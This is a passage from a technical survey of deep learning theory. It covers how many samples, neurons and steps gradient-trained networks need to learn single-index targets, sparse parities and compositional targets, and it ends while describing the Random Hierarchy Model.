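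During the first phase, each step approximately multiplies a neuron's weights by the matrix estimated from the samples. Suppose two hidden directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, the noise has eigenvalues of at most 0.1, and each step multiplies every component by its eigenvalue. With d = 10,000, the noise in a random weight vector starts about 100 times larger than either hidden component. After five steps, the noise is about 3% of the weaker hidden component. But after 20 steps, the weaker component is about a million times smaller than the stronger one, and all the neurons point in nearly the same direction. The first phase therefore has to stop after the noise has become small but before the weaker component is lost, and the number of steps this takes grows with d.

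This theorem gives the right power of d but not the exact number of samples. Montanari and Wang (2026) study standard gradient descent on a two-layer network when n/d approaches a constant. According to Zhang and colleagues, Montanari and Wang find the precise value of this constant at which the network begins to recover the first direction that requires a quadratic correlation. This result does not show that the network recovers all the directions, so it does not bound the final test error.

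### Directions related by symmetry

The number of hidden directions can also grow with d. In *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026) study targets that sum the same polynomial link function over k cyclic shifts of one hidden direction, where k grows more slowly than √d. For q ≥ 3, an ordinary two-layer network trained by online SGD needs about k·d^(q−1) samples to weakly recover one of these directions.

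A network that shares its weights across shifts, as convolutional networks do, needs only d^(q−1) samples, and so does an ordinary network trained on all k shifted copies of each sample. The copies reduce the noise in the gradient without changing its average, and the lower noise allows a larger step size. With 50 directions, either method needs about 50 times fewer fresh samples, although processing the copies takes more computation per sample.

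### Sparse hidden directions

A hidden direction u can itself be sparse, with only k of its d entries nonzero, so that the target depends on a single combination of k inputs. If online SGD on the sphere starts in a uniformly random direction, it needs as many samples to learn a sparse u as any other u, because rotating the inputs and u together does not change how the algorithm behaves.

An algorithm that examines the coordinates separately can do better. Suppose the k nonzero entries all equal 1/√k, and the learner applies a label transformation that lowers the exponent to q*. The transformed label then has correlation of about k^(−q*/2) with the degree-q* Hermite polynomial of each relevant input, and zero correlation with that of each irrelevant input. Estimating these correlations from n samples gives an error of about 1/√n, so about k^(q*) log d samples are enough to distinguish the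 relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones.

Chen and colleagues prove that gradient-based training of a two-layer network can succeed with k^(q*) samples, up to logarithmic factors, when k is much smaller than √d. They perturb the weights to exploit the sparsity, and they prove a matching lower bound for statistical query algorithms. With d = 1,000,000 inputs, k = 100 nonzero entries and q* = 2, the bound is on the order of 10,000 samples instead of a million. The advantage of sparsity disappears at k = √d, where k^(q*) equals d^(q*/2).

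## Random initialisation and network width

How quickly a neuron finds a hidden direction depends on its initial overlap with that direction, which is random. Each additional neuron is another random draw, so a wider network has more chances of including one with a large initial overlap. In proofs, random initial weights also stop the neurons from being copies of one another and give the output layer varied features to combine.

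### What random weights provide

Suppose two hidden neurons start with the same input weights, bias and output weight. They produce the same output on every sample, so they receive equal gradients and stay identical throughout training. A thousand such copies can represent only what one neuron with a larger output weight can. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives this as the reason not to set all the initial weights to zero. Random minibatches leave the neurons identical, because both receive the same samples. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that dropout can separate them, because it switches off random neurons during training. Independent random initial weights avoid the problem from the start.

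Random neurons can be useful even if their weights never change. With two inputs and weights of ±1, there are four possible ReLU neurons. Those with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to |x₁ + x₂|, and those with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to |x₁ − x₂|. Since

x₁x₂ = ½|x₁ + x₂| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

the output layer can learn this parity without any training of the hidden layer. If the signs are random, it takes about eight neurons on average to obtain all four patterns.

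When there are many input variables, a randomly initialised network would usually need too many neurons to contain the right features from the start, so proofs rely on neurons that initially overlap slightly with those features. For example, Lee and colleagues show that a nearly constant fraction of neurons starts with an overlap above a certain threshold, and they track those neurons through the first phase of training.

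### How many neurons for one good start

If each neuron has probability p of starting well, all N neurons start badly with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). For a 99% chance of at least one good start, N has to be about 4.6/p.

A neuron's initial overlap with a hidden direction is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d. It exceeds 3/√d with probability 0.00135, so about 3,400 neurons are enough for one of them to start above that value. When the information exponent is 3 and the step size is well chosen, the number of samples needed to reach a constant overlap is inversely proportional to the square of the initial overlap. A neuron that starts at 3/√d therefore needs about one-ninth as many samples as one that starts at 1/√d.

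Widening the network further brings little benefit, because the largest initial overlap among N neurons is only about √(2 ln N/d). For d = 1,000, the probability that a neuron starts with an overlap of 0.5 is below 10⁻⁶⁰, so gradient descent still has to produce most of the overlap.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) studies targets that are sums of many single-index terms of different strengths. Online SGD learns the directions one after another, in an order that depends on each term's strength and its overlap with the closest neuron at initialisation. To recover all the directions, the number of neurons needs to exceed the number of directions by only a logarithmic factor. The same factor appears in the coupon-collector problem. If each neuron were equally likely to end up at any of 100 directions, covering them all would take 519 neurons on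 average.

### Width, samples, steps and luck

For sparse parities, a good start can save far more than a logarithmic factor. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, treat width, samples, steps and luck as resources that can partly replace one another. Consider a network with P weights that trains for T steps, with a worst-case error of up to τ in each entry of the gradient. Let M be the number of possible sets of k inputs. If

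PT/(τ²δ) ≤ M/2

then for at least one parity, the whole course of training is independent of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The number δ therefore limits how much luck can help.

With d = 1,000 and k = 6, there are M ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵ possible parities. Suppose a network has a million weights and gradients about as precise as an average over 10,000 samples. For the hardest parity, it has at most a 10% chance of picking up any information about the target in its first 6,800 steps.

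Edelman and colleagues also prove that, with gradient descent, a wider network can learn from fewer samples. In their sparse initialisation, each hidden neuron starts with s randomly chosen input weights set to 1 and the rest set to 0, and all the weights can change during training. They use a standard two-layer ReLU network and train it repeatedly on a fixed set of samples, with a penalty on large weights.

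If s is sufficiently large compared with k, a neuron's s inputs include all k relevant ones with probability of about (s/d)^k. To tell the relevant inputs from the others, such a neuron needs a gradient precision that corresponds to about s^(k−1) samples instead of d^(k−1). A smaller s makes these lucky neurons rarer but reduces the number of samples each one needs. The theorem covers even k and gives the following requirements, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on k:

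| Nonzero initial weights per neuron | Width | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fraction of d | Independent of d | d^(k+1) |
| s | (d/s)^k | s^(k−1)d² |
| A constant | d^k | d² |

The number of steps does not depend on d. For k = 4, dividing s by ten multiplies the width by 10,000 and divides the number of samples by 1,000. The factor d² comes from the analysis of unclipped gradients, and clipping large gradients would remove it.

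A neuron can also start with only s nonzero weights, where s is less than k. If all s belong to relevant inputs, training only has to identify the remaining k − s. With a width of about (d/k)^s and about (d/k)^(k−s−1) samples, a single gradient step then produces a small subnetwork that approximately computes the parity. For d = 600 and k = 6, starting with two nonzero weights per neuron requires on the order of 10,000 neurons and a million samples, while starting with four requires on the order of 100 million neurons but only about 100 samples. This result covers one step, and there is no proof that further training makes the whole network compute the parity.

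In about 200,000 training runs, Edelman and colleagues varied the width from 10 to 100,000 and the training set from 100 to 1,000,000 samples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps, even with ordinary dense initial weights. Sparse initialisation further raised the success rate and reduced the data and steps needed, and two nonzero weights per neuron worked best in smaller tests. More data sometimes made success rarer and training slower, but this effect disappeared in wider networks. On 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, greater width usually helped and sparse initialisation sometimes did. Some of these networks outperformed tuned random forests, although Edelman and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

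### Exchanging width for precision and time

Singh and colleagues analysed how the width needed for sparse parities depends on the precision of the gradient. A learner can identify the parity from a single round of gradient queries in either of two extreme cases:

- With constant precision, a width of about d^(k−1) is enough, because the network can contain a neuron for every parity of k − 1 inputs.
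- With τ² of about d^(−(k−1)), the gradient of a single neuron can reveal the relevant inputs. The network needs only about k neurons, and it needs that many in order to represent the parity afterwards.

Between these extremes, the width falls in proportion to τ², up to a logarithmic factor. For d = 100 and k = 4, the width is on the order of a million neurons at constant precision and a thousand when τ is about 0.03. However, the learner recovers the inputs with a decoding rule designed for parities, not with ordinary gradient descent.

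Longer training can also replace width if information accumulates over time. Averaging over n fresh samples gives a precision of about 1/√n, so the effective width times n has to be about d^(k−1). This calculation is exact only if the hidden layer stays fixed while the samples accumulate. Singh and colleagues argue that it is a reasonable approximation early in training, when the hidden layer changes slowly.

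They tested the prediction for k = 3 with 5 to 11 inputs. Their estimate of effective width, summed over the training steps until the network succeeded, grew roughly as d², as predicted. In a separate test with ten inputs, networks with greater effective width kept fitting the training data faster, but beyond a certain point they did not reach good test accuracy any sooner. One possible explanation is that the output layer fits the training labels so quickly that little error remains to train the hidden layer. Because the experiments used so few inputs, they are only weak evidence about the exponent.

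### Lower bounds for one fixed function

Query bounds cannot show that one fixed function is hard, because a learner could have that function built in and return it without making any queries. In the counting argument, there is then only one candidate. Yet ordinary networks fail to learn the full parity, x₁x₂⋯x_d, even when d is only moderately large.

The network's symmetry can be used to show that some individual functions are hard to learn. If a fully connected network's initial weights are drawn independently from a single distribution, renumbering the inputs does not change its chance of success. A network that learns a function therefore also learns every version of it with permuted inputs, and a query bound applies to this family. The parity of 25 out of 50 inputs is hard to learn because it has about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ versions, but the argument gives no bound for the parity of all 50, which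 has only one.

In *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) use this symmetry to relate hardness to the initial weights. They define the initial alignment as the largest average squared correlation between the target and any neuron's output, where the average is over the random initial weights. Their theorem concerns Boolean targets whose alignment with a neuron with Gaussian weights and a suitable activation, such as a ReLU, shrinks faster than any power of 1/d. Noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network of polynomial size cannot learn such a target in polynomial time once irrelevant inputs are added to bring the total to d^(1+ε), for any fixed ε > 0.

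The condition on the activation is necessary. A neuron with a quadratic activation has zero alignment with x₁x₂x₃, although gradient descent can learn that function. The proof also requires the extra inputs, because they give the target many permuted versions. The theorem therefore covers the product of d inputs when there are also enough irrelevant inputs, but not the full parity.

### ±1 weights and Gaussian weights

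The full parity does not change when its inputs are permuted, and gradient descent can learn it if the initial weights reflect this symmetry, for instance if all the first-layer weights equal 1. *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks* (2019) showed that learning can succeed with an initialisation based on symmetry and fail without one.

Random weights can also work if they are all ±1. Let r be the number of inputs whose sign differs from that of their weight. Then

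⟨w, x⟩ = d − 2r

x₁x₂⋯x_d = (−1)^r · w₁w₂⋯w_d

so the neuron's weighted sum is enough to determine the label up to a sign that is the same for every input. With a suitable bias, the neuron's output has a correlation of about 1/√d with the label. Gaussian weights have different magnitudes, so the weighted sum no longer gives r directly, and a typical neuron's correlation with the label is exponentially small.

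Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that with ±1 weights, a single gradient step on the output layer is enough. The output weights start at zero and the loss is the correlation loss, so the step gives each neuron an output weight proportional to its correlation with the label. Let Δ be the size of that correlation and R the largest value of the activation. The required width follows from comparing signal with random variation:

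1. On any input, a neuron contributes Δ² times the correct label on average, so N neurons contribute NΔ².
2. Each contribution has size at most ΔR, so the sum varies randomly by at most about √N·ΔR.
3. For the sum to have the right sign on all 2^d inputs, the signal has to exceed this variation by a factor of about √d. This requires N to be about dR²/Δ².

For a ReLU, R is about d and Δ² is about 1/d, so the width N is about d⁴. Clipping the ReLU at 5 makes R constant and reduces N to about d². For d = 50, ignoring constants, the width falls from about six million neurons to 2,500.

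Training with the hinge loss, a common loss for classification, provably still succeeds if each ±1 weight has added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to a constant times 1/d. If the standard deviation is instead a sufficiently large constant, noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss beats guessing by at most an exponentially small amount, unless the width, the number of steps or another parameter is exponentially large. The same is true for purely Gaussian weights. It is unknown where between these noise levels learning begins to fail.

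The proof of failure needs only one target, the parity, rather than a family of targets. It uses the gradient alignment, which is the average squared distance at initialisation between the gradient for the parity and the gradient for random labels. If this distance stays tiny when random noise shifts the initial weights, training on the parity follows almost the same path as training on random labels.

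In experiments with 50 inputs, Abbe and colleagues trained all the layers of a four-layer ReLU network together to learn the full parity. Accuracy fell as the noise in the initial weights increased. The network still learned something at standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, but failed at those levels when there were more inputs. Setting a fifth or more of the initial ±1 weights to zero also prevented learning. If a first-layer neuron has a zero weight, its initial output doesn't depend on the corresponding input, so its correlation with the full parity is exactly zero. Sparse initialisation therefore hurts when the target depends on every input, although it helps when only a few unknown inputs matter.

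Shoshani and Shamir's hardness result for fixed parities also depends on Gaussian initial weights, which make a ReLU neuron's on-off state almost uncorrelated with the parity. For the full parity of 201 inputs, a neuron with ±1 weights and no bias has a correlation of about 0.028 in absolute value. With Gaussian weights, the root-mean-square correlation is at most 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

The derivation of the Gaussian bound uses two independent inputs x and x′. The probability that a random neuron is active on both depends only on ⟨x, x′⟩/d and is a power series in that quantity. Multiplying this series by the labels of both inputs and then averaging over the inputs gives the average squared correlation. A term of degree j involves at most j coordinates, so for a parity of k coordinates, every term of degree below k averages to zero. The remaining terms add up to an exponentially small number.

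Shoshani and Shamir also prove a version of their result for the squared loss, but only for a single neuron. For even k of at least 4, a suitable neuron would reduce the loss from 1 to 1 − 1/(8k²) or less, but the loss under gradient descent with injected noise stays exponentially close to 1. Extending this to whole networks and to ordinary SGD remains open.

### From infinite width to finite width

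Some proofs remove the randomness of individual draws by letting the width go to infinity. Under the mean-field scaling, the distribution of neurons then evolves deterministically, and symmetries can reduce its equation to a few variables. A guarantee for a real network requires proving that a finite number of neurons stays close to this limit. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means the independence of the neurons at the start.

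Initially, N independent neurons approximate the output of the infinite network with an average squared error of about 1/N. During training, the neurons influence one another through the network's output, and their errors can grow. A proof tracks this growth by pairing each neuron with a reference neuron that starts from the same weights but moves as it would in the infinite network.

The standard bound, based on Grönwall's inequality, assumes that the distance between the two always grows at the highest possible rate. The resulting factor is exponential in the training time, which is acceptable if training takes constant or logarithmic time. For a single-index target with information exponent q ≥ 4, however, training takes about d^((q−2)/2) time.

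This bound can be very pessimistic. For q = 4, the overlap m grows at a rate of about m³, so if d = 100, m takes 48 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. A small error in m grows at a relative rate of 3m², which never exceeds 0.75 over this period, so the standard bound allows the error to grow by a factor of e³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. The true factor is (0.5/0.1)³ = 125, because the error grows slowly while m is small, which is most of that time.

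Glasgow and colleagues use a similar relationship between a neuron's speed and its sensitivity to errors. They also show that errors do not propagate repeatedly between neurons in a way that would restore exponential growth. Their theorem applies when the network's activation equals the link function, and the link function is an even polynomial with non-negative Hermite coefficients and q ≥ 4. A network with at least d^(13q) neurons, trained on at least d^(11q) samples, then learns the target nearly as well as the infinite network.

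For q = 4, these bounds are d⁵² neurons and d⁴⁴ samples, so even ten inputs would require 10⁵² neurons. Online SGD with a single matching neuron needs only about d³ samples, compared with d⁴⁴ here. The exponents are so large partly because the proof combines several worst-case estimates. It requires the sampling error, which shrinks only as 1/√N, to be smaller than one divided by the product of the fourth power of the largest error growth and the cube of the training time.

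The theorem is important because it shows that polynomial width is enough for a polynomially long training time, which earlier mean-field analyses had not shown for two-layer networks. Its exponents depend on q, not on the degree of the polynomial. Kernel methods need about d^p samples for a polynomial of degree p, so for q = 4 the theorem's sample bound improves on theirs only when p is above 44.

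*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) extends the comparison to unlimited training times. Errors grow at a relative rate of at most a constant times the square root of the infinite network's loss. Their total growth is therefore bounded if the integral of that square root over time is finite, which holds when the loss falls faster than 1/t². If this integral is also at most of order log d, then numbers of neurons, samples and steps polynomial in d/ε are enough to reach a loss of ε.

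This result requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss near its minimum, but the logarithmic limit excludes targets with long initial plateaus, such as single-index targets with q ≥ 4. The result also requires the infinite network to learn fast enough. In experiments on synthetic targets, this condition often held when the target corresponded to a smooth distribution of neurons.

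## Compositions of two functions and three-layer networks

Two-layer networks can learn functions of a few hidden directions, but some simple targets depend on every direction. For Gaussian inputs, let

p(x) = √(2/d) · (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + …)

with one product for each of d/2 pairs of inputs, and let the label be y = g(p(x)). Every input matters, but the label depends on the inputs only through the single number p(x). The learner knows neither the pairing nor g. If it could compute the nonlinear feature p, it would only have to fit a function of one variable. A three-layer network can split the task in this way.

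### How the label reveals the feature

Suppose g(z) = z³, so the label is a polynomial of degree 6, and the learner begins by looking for the quadratic polynomial that fits it best. The coefficient of x₁x₂ in that polynomial is the average of y·x₁x₂. If p contains L = d/2 products, this average is

(9 + 3(L − 1)) / L^(3/2)

The 9 is the average of (x₁x₂)⁴. The rest comes from the terms of p³ that contain x₁x₂ once and another product twice.

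The coefficient of x₁x₂ in p is 1/√L, so the fit multiplies it by 3 + 6/L. The fit scales every other product in p by the same factor, and all remaining terms of degree 2 or less have coefficient zero in the fit. The best quadratic fit to p³ is therefore a multiple of p, which is 3.12p when d = 100. For large d, this fit leaves about 40% of the label's variance unexplained, but it identifies the feature.

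Wang and colleagues prove a general version for a polynomial p of degree k. Up to an error of order 1/√d, the degree-k part of g(p(x)) is p(x) times the average slope of g, E[g′(z)], where z is a standard normal variable. The lower-degree parts are similarly small. This holds because p is a sum of many independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian. Most other degree-k polynomials that are uncorrelated with p are also nearly independent of it, so they hardly correlate with any function of p.

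The argument requires the average slope of g to be nonzero, which means that g has information exponent 1. If g(z) = z² − 1, the best quadratic fit to the label in the example is 2(‖x‖² − d)/d, which does not depend on the pairing.

The variance of the feature p must also come from many terms. Suppose x₁x₂ accounted for half the variance of p and many small terms for the rest. In the best quadratic fit to p³, the weight of x₁x₂ relative to the small terms would be twice what it is in p, and no function of this distorted feature could reproduce the label. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that p is a sum of about d terms of comparable size. Each term is a pure degree-k Hermite polynomial in at most k directions, and different terms use perpendicular directions.

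### Learning the feature, then the outer function

In their network, a two-layer network with random hidden weights and a degree-k polynomial activation computes a single number. This number goes directly to the output and also through a layer of ReLUs. Training has two stages:

1. The output weights of the ReLU layer start at zero, so at first the network outputs the single number. Gradient descent trains the inner network's output weights to fit the label, which produces approximately a multiple of p.
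2. The inner network then stays fixed. Gradient descent trains the output weights of the ReLU layer on new samples, fitting g as a function of one variable.

Both stages are convex problems, and the innermost weights never change. The first stage needs about dᵏ samples and a width of about dᵏ, while the second needs far fewer samples. When g has degree q, kernel methods need about d^(kq) samples. In the example (k = 2, q = 3), this is d⁶ samples instead of d², or a trillion instead of ten thousand when d = 100. A general quadratic feature has about d²/2 unknown coefficients, so the number of samples needed cannot grow more slowly than d².

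The error starts to vanish at around dᵏ samples, but it vanishes slowly. For any α between 0 and 1, the theorem gives a squared error of about d^(−α) from d^(k+3α) samples. With d = 100 and k = 2, a squared error of 0.1 takes about ten million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Wang and colleagues also trained all the weights together with Adam, a common variant of SGD, on the cube of a degree-3 feature p. For d between 16 and 40, the test error approached zero at roughly d³ samples. The correlation between the network's single number and p approached 1 at about the same sample size, so joint training also seems to learn the feature.

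### What a single gradient step can find

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, give a more general theorem that does not assume a particular form for the target. Their first layer also stays at its random initial weights and computes a list of features h(x). The second layer's weights start at zero and take one gradient step, which moves each active neuron's weights in proportion to the average of y·h(x). On a new input x′, each of these neurons then receives a multiple of

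φ(x′) = average over x of y·⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩

Training the output layer afterwards fits a function of φ. The theorem bounds the test error by the sum of three terms, which measure how far the target is from a smooth function of φ, how accurately the samples determine φ, and how complex that smooth function is.

For y = g(xᵀAx) with inputs on a sphere, the averaging in φ multiplies the degree-j part of the label by at most about d^(−j). The quadratic part therefore dominates and is approximately a multiple of xᵀAx. A kernel method must also recover the strongly suppressed high-degree parts, but here the output layer can compute them from the feature.

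The number of samples n needed depends on the first layer's activation. The quadratic signal in φ has size about 1/d², and the sampling error is about √(M/n), where M is the largest factor by which the averaging multiplies any part of a function. If the activation has a constant term, as the ReLU does, M does not shrink with d, and the signal exceeds the error only when n is above d⁴. Removing the constant and linear terms reduces M to about 1/d², so n only has to be above d². The original theorem gave d⁴ in both cases, and Nichani and colleagues added the d² rate in an April 2025 revision.

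The outer function can be any function with bounded slope, a nonzero average slope and a second derivative that grows at most polynomially. Even with unlimited samples, the error bound is still of order d^(−1/6), which is 0.1 when d is a million.

Existing guarantees for two-layer networks are much weaker on these targets. If g has degree q, the kernel regime requires d^(2q) samples, and the better guarantees for trained hidden layers apply only when the target depends on a few directions. Nichani and colleagues conjecture that for every two-layer network, the exponent of d in the required number of samples grows in proportion to q. This is unproven, so the comparison of sample counts is between the best known guarantees.

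### Several nonlinear features

Fu, Nichani and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks*, study targets that depend on r quadratic features, with r much smaller than the input dimension d. They start the second layer's weights at small random values, and one gradient step multiplies each neuron's weights by the average of y·h(x)h(x)ᵀ. Different neurons then learn different combinations of the features, which together span all r features. If the weights started at zero, every neuron would learn the same combination.

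This method relies on the curvature of the outer function g rather than its slope. The matrix of g's average second derivatives must have no eigenvalue close to zero, or the method would miss some features. The linear part of g must also be nearly zero. Otherwise a single linear combination of the features would dominate, and all the neurons would learn it. The sum of the squared features satisfies both conditions, but the sum of the features does not. With one feature, the result covers g(z) = z² − 1, for which the slope-based method fails.

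The first stage takes about d⁴ samples for any fixed r and any fixed degree of g, compared with d^(2q) for a kernel method. The power d⁴ is nearly the best possible for methods that learn the features in one gradient step, but the inner width must be at least about d⁶. Once the network has learned the features, it can learn a different degree-q polynomial of them by retraining only its output layer. The number of extra samples needed depends on r and q but hardly on d.

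### What is proved about two-layer networks

For a few targets, researchers have proved that a small two-layer network with moderate weights cannot represent the target accurately, so no training method can produce one that does. They have also proved that gradient descent learns these targets when the network has an extra nonlinear layer.

That second step is essential because a target can be easy to represent with three layers and still be hard to learn. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) gives a family of functions that separates two-layer from three-layer networks but that no statistical query algorithm can learn even slightly better than chance. It also conjectures the same of every sufficiently rich class that two-layer networks of polynomial width cannot approximate even weakly. If the conjecture holds, provable separations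 would have to use targets that two-layer networks can fit roughly but not accurately.

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, use ball indicators, which equal 1 if ‖x‖ is below some radius and 0 otherwise. Their stronger network has one random, fixed hidden layer and a clipped ReLU at the output. Gradient descent trains only the weights between them and learns the target from polynomially many samples, although Nichani and colleagues put the bound at d³⁶. The paper proves two limits for networks without the output nonlinearity:

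- Under one heavy-tailed input distribution, they cannot reach a squared error below order 1/d⁴ unless their width is exponential in d.
- Under a distribution with bounded inputs, a squared error of order 1/m² requires a width or weight norm exponential in d or m. Standard gradient descent changes the weights only gradually, so reaching such large weights takes exponentially many steps.

Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, train both hidden layers on the target ReLU(1 − ‖x‖). The first layer's neurons start spread evenly over all directions, so their average output is nearly proportional to ‖x‖, and the proof shows that it remains so while the second layer learns the outer function. The network has polynomial width, but no two-layer network of polynomial width can fit the target to high accuracy under the theorem's heavy-tailed distribution.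 Training uses gradient flow on the population loss with clipped gradients, so the theorem does not bound the number of samples needed.

In both cases the feature is ‖x‖, which random neurons can compute without learning anything from the labels. Nichani and colleagues give a separation in which the network has to discover the feature. One of their targets is ReLU(s − t), where s is the squared length of the input's projection onto an unknown subspace of dimension d/2, t is the squared length of the rest, and both are divided by √d. Their three-layer network learns it with about d⁴ samples. For a two-layer network to reach a squared error of ε, its width or its largest weight must be at least about

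(dε)^(C/√ε)

where C is a constant. For fixed ε this is only a power of d, so the separation becomes superpolynomial only as the required error shrinks with d. As with the ball indicators, the limit concerns the size and weights of the two-layer network and the time to train it, not the number of samples it needs.

### Reducing the dimension layer by layer

In the theorems of Wang, Nichani, Fu and their colleagues, the first layer never trains. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, train all three layers on targets with a hidden linear layer as well as a hidden nonlinear feature. The d inputs determine D hidden variables z₁, …, z_D, which are the components of x along D perpendicular directions. D grows as a power of d smaller than 1. The label is

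y = g(h), where h = (P(z₁) + … + P(z_D))/√D

and P is a polynomial of degree k. Each layer of the network reduces the dimension of the remaining problem:

1. The first layer finds the D directions. They have dD coordinates in total, and this takes about dD samples.
2. The second layer learns h, a degree-k polynomial in D variables, from about Dᵏ samples.
3. The output layer fits g, a function of one variable, with few further samples.

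In their main example, D = √d, P is the sum of the second and third Hermite polynomials, and g is a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which is an S-shaped function. Both dD and D³ then equal d^1.5. The table shows what Dandi and colleagues expect each method to learn:

| Samples | Kernel method | Two-layer network | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| d^1.5 | Nothing | Terms up to degree 3 in the hidden variables | The whole function |
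| d² | Terms up to degree 2 in the inputs | No more than before | The whole function |
| d³ | Terms up to degree 3 in the inputs | Terms up to degree 6 in the hidden variables | The whole function |

A two-layer network can also find the D directions, but it then has to fit the rest of the target with random features of D variables. This account of two-layer networks is heuristic, because the main theorem proves only that the three-layer network succeeds.

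In the theorem's training procedure, the first layer takes a number of steps polylogarithmic in d, each on a fresh batch, and rescales its neurons to length 1. The second layer takes one step, with its gradient multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix of the features. Without this correction, the second stage would need D^(2k) samples instead of Dᵏ. The output layer is then fitted by penalised least squares. The theorem requires g to have information exponent 1 and P to correlate with the second Hermite polynomial. It also has a technical condition that g be uncorrelated with the Hermite polynomials of degrees 2 to k. The tanh example violates this condition because tanh correlates with the third Hermite polynomial.

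In simulations of this example, the kernel method did no better than chance until n was about d²/2, and then learned only the quadratic part. Two-layer and three-layer networks both began to learn at around d^1.5 samples, and the three-layer network eventually reached a lower error than the best possible quadratic and cubic fit. Training all the layers together by ordinary minibatch gradient descent gave similar results. In both cases, the overlaps with the hidden directions and with h rose at around d^1.5 samples, though gradually, as expected at moderate d.

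Dandi and colleagues predict the same successive reductions for targets with more levels, but their theorem for those targets assumes that the earlier layers have already recovered their features perfectly. Under that assumption, one gradient step recovers the next feature. The theorem does not show that training can reach that point, or that errors in the earlier layers stay harmless.

### Finding the features from eigenvectors

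*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) replaces gradient descent with an explicit eigenvector calculation. Its targets have D intermediate features, each a random degree-k polynomial of all the inputs. A random quadratic form combines these features, and an outer function g is applied to the result. For k = 2, the method computes all the quadratic Hermite features of the input and averages the product of the label and each pair of these features. These averages form a large matrix whose D leading eigenvectors should reveal the intermediate features. The same calculation on those D features estimates the quadratic form, and a one-dimensional regression fits g.

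Counting unknown coefficients suggests that about dᵏD samples are enough. If k = 2, D = √d and g is the identity, that is about d^2.5 samples, while a kernel method needs about d⁴ because the label has degree 4. When d = 100, these counts are a hundred thousand and a hundred million. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error and the overlap with the true features changed near d^2.5 samples. In one run with d = 100 and a million samples, ten of the matrix's 5,050 eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest, matching the ten intermediate features.

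The proof applies only when D grows more slowly than d^(1/3), which excludes the simulated case. It shows only that the matrix has nearly the right values along the true features, and the claim that its leading eigenvectors recover those features is a conjecture. The bound for the second step also assumes that the learner already has the true features.

In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) develop a version that uses random nonlinear features instead of Hermite polynomials and can repeat the calculation at any number of layers. They derive it as an approximation to the early phase of layerwise gradient descent when the initial weights are very small, and much smaller in later layers than in earlier ones. Each layer keeps the features whose values or squares correlate most strongly with the label. This method can therefore learn a composition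 only if every intermediate feature, or its square, correlates with the final label.

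## Deep hierarchies learned one layer at a time

When the target has more than two levels, small errors in the first learned features could grow at every later stage. The theorems on three-layer networks do not rule this out, but two theorems from 2026 do, for certain targets whose number of levels increases with the number of inputs. Both apply to deep networks trained from the bottom up, one layer at a time, using only inputs and final labels.

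### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first family of targets, the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates inputs from labels, much as a grammar generates sentences. The label is a symbol, and a rule replaces it with a patch of s symbols. Further rules replace each of those with s new symbols, and after L rounds the resulting d = s^L symbols form the input.

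Each symbol has m rules, which are drawn at random once. Each time the generator rewrites the symbol, it picks one of these rules. The m patches that can replace a symbol are synonyms. No patch can come from two different symbols, so the input determines the label. The learner is not given the symbols between the label and the input.

A small example has L = 2, s = 2 and m = 3:

| Label | Pairs it can become |
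|---|---|
| A | pp, pq, qr |
| B | qp, qq, rr |
| C | rp, rq, pr |

The hidden symbols p, q and r each become one of three pairs of input letters. If p can become aa, bc or cb, and q can become ab, ca or cc, then A might become pq and then bcab.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks of various depths on such tasks with ordinary SGD on a fixed training set. They scaled the networks so that hidden features could change during training at any width. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every patch, needed L + 1 layers and about m^L times as many samples as labels to bring their error below a tenth of that of random guessing. Vocabulary size made no difference, and fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results. Because d = s^L, the factor m^L equals d^(ln m/ln s).

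Two-layer networks did much worse. In tests with L = s = 2 and as many rules as the vocabulary allows, they had to train on a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs, whose number is exponential in d, just to reduce the error to 70% of that of random guessing. Deep networks in the kernel regime also needed exponentially many samples, even when their architecture matched the tree.

To find out what the successful networks had learned, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped patches for their synonyms and measured how much each hidden layer's output changed. From the second layer upwards, the change became small at about the sample size where the test error dropped, so the networks had learned to treat synonyms alike.

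### Label frequencies reveal the synonyms

Suppose a learner in the example looks only at the first two letters. If they are aa, the hidden symbol is p. Three equally likely pairs start with p. Two of them, pp and pq, come from A, and the third, pr, comes from C, so the label is A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. The same probabilities hold for bc and cb, the synonyms of aa.

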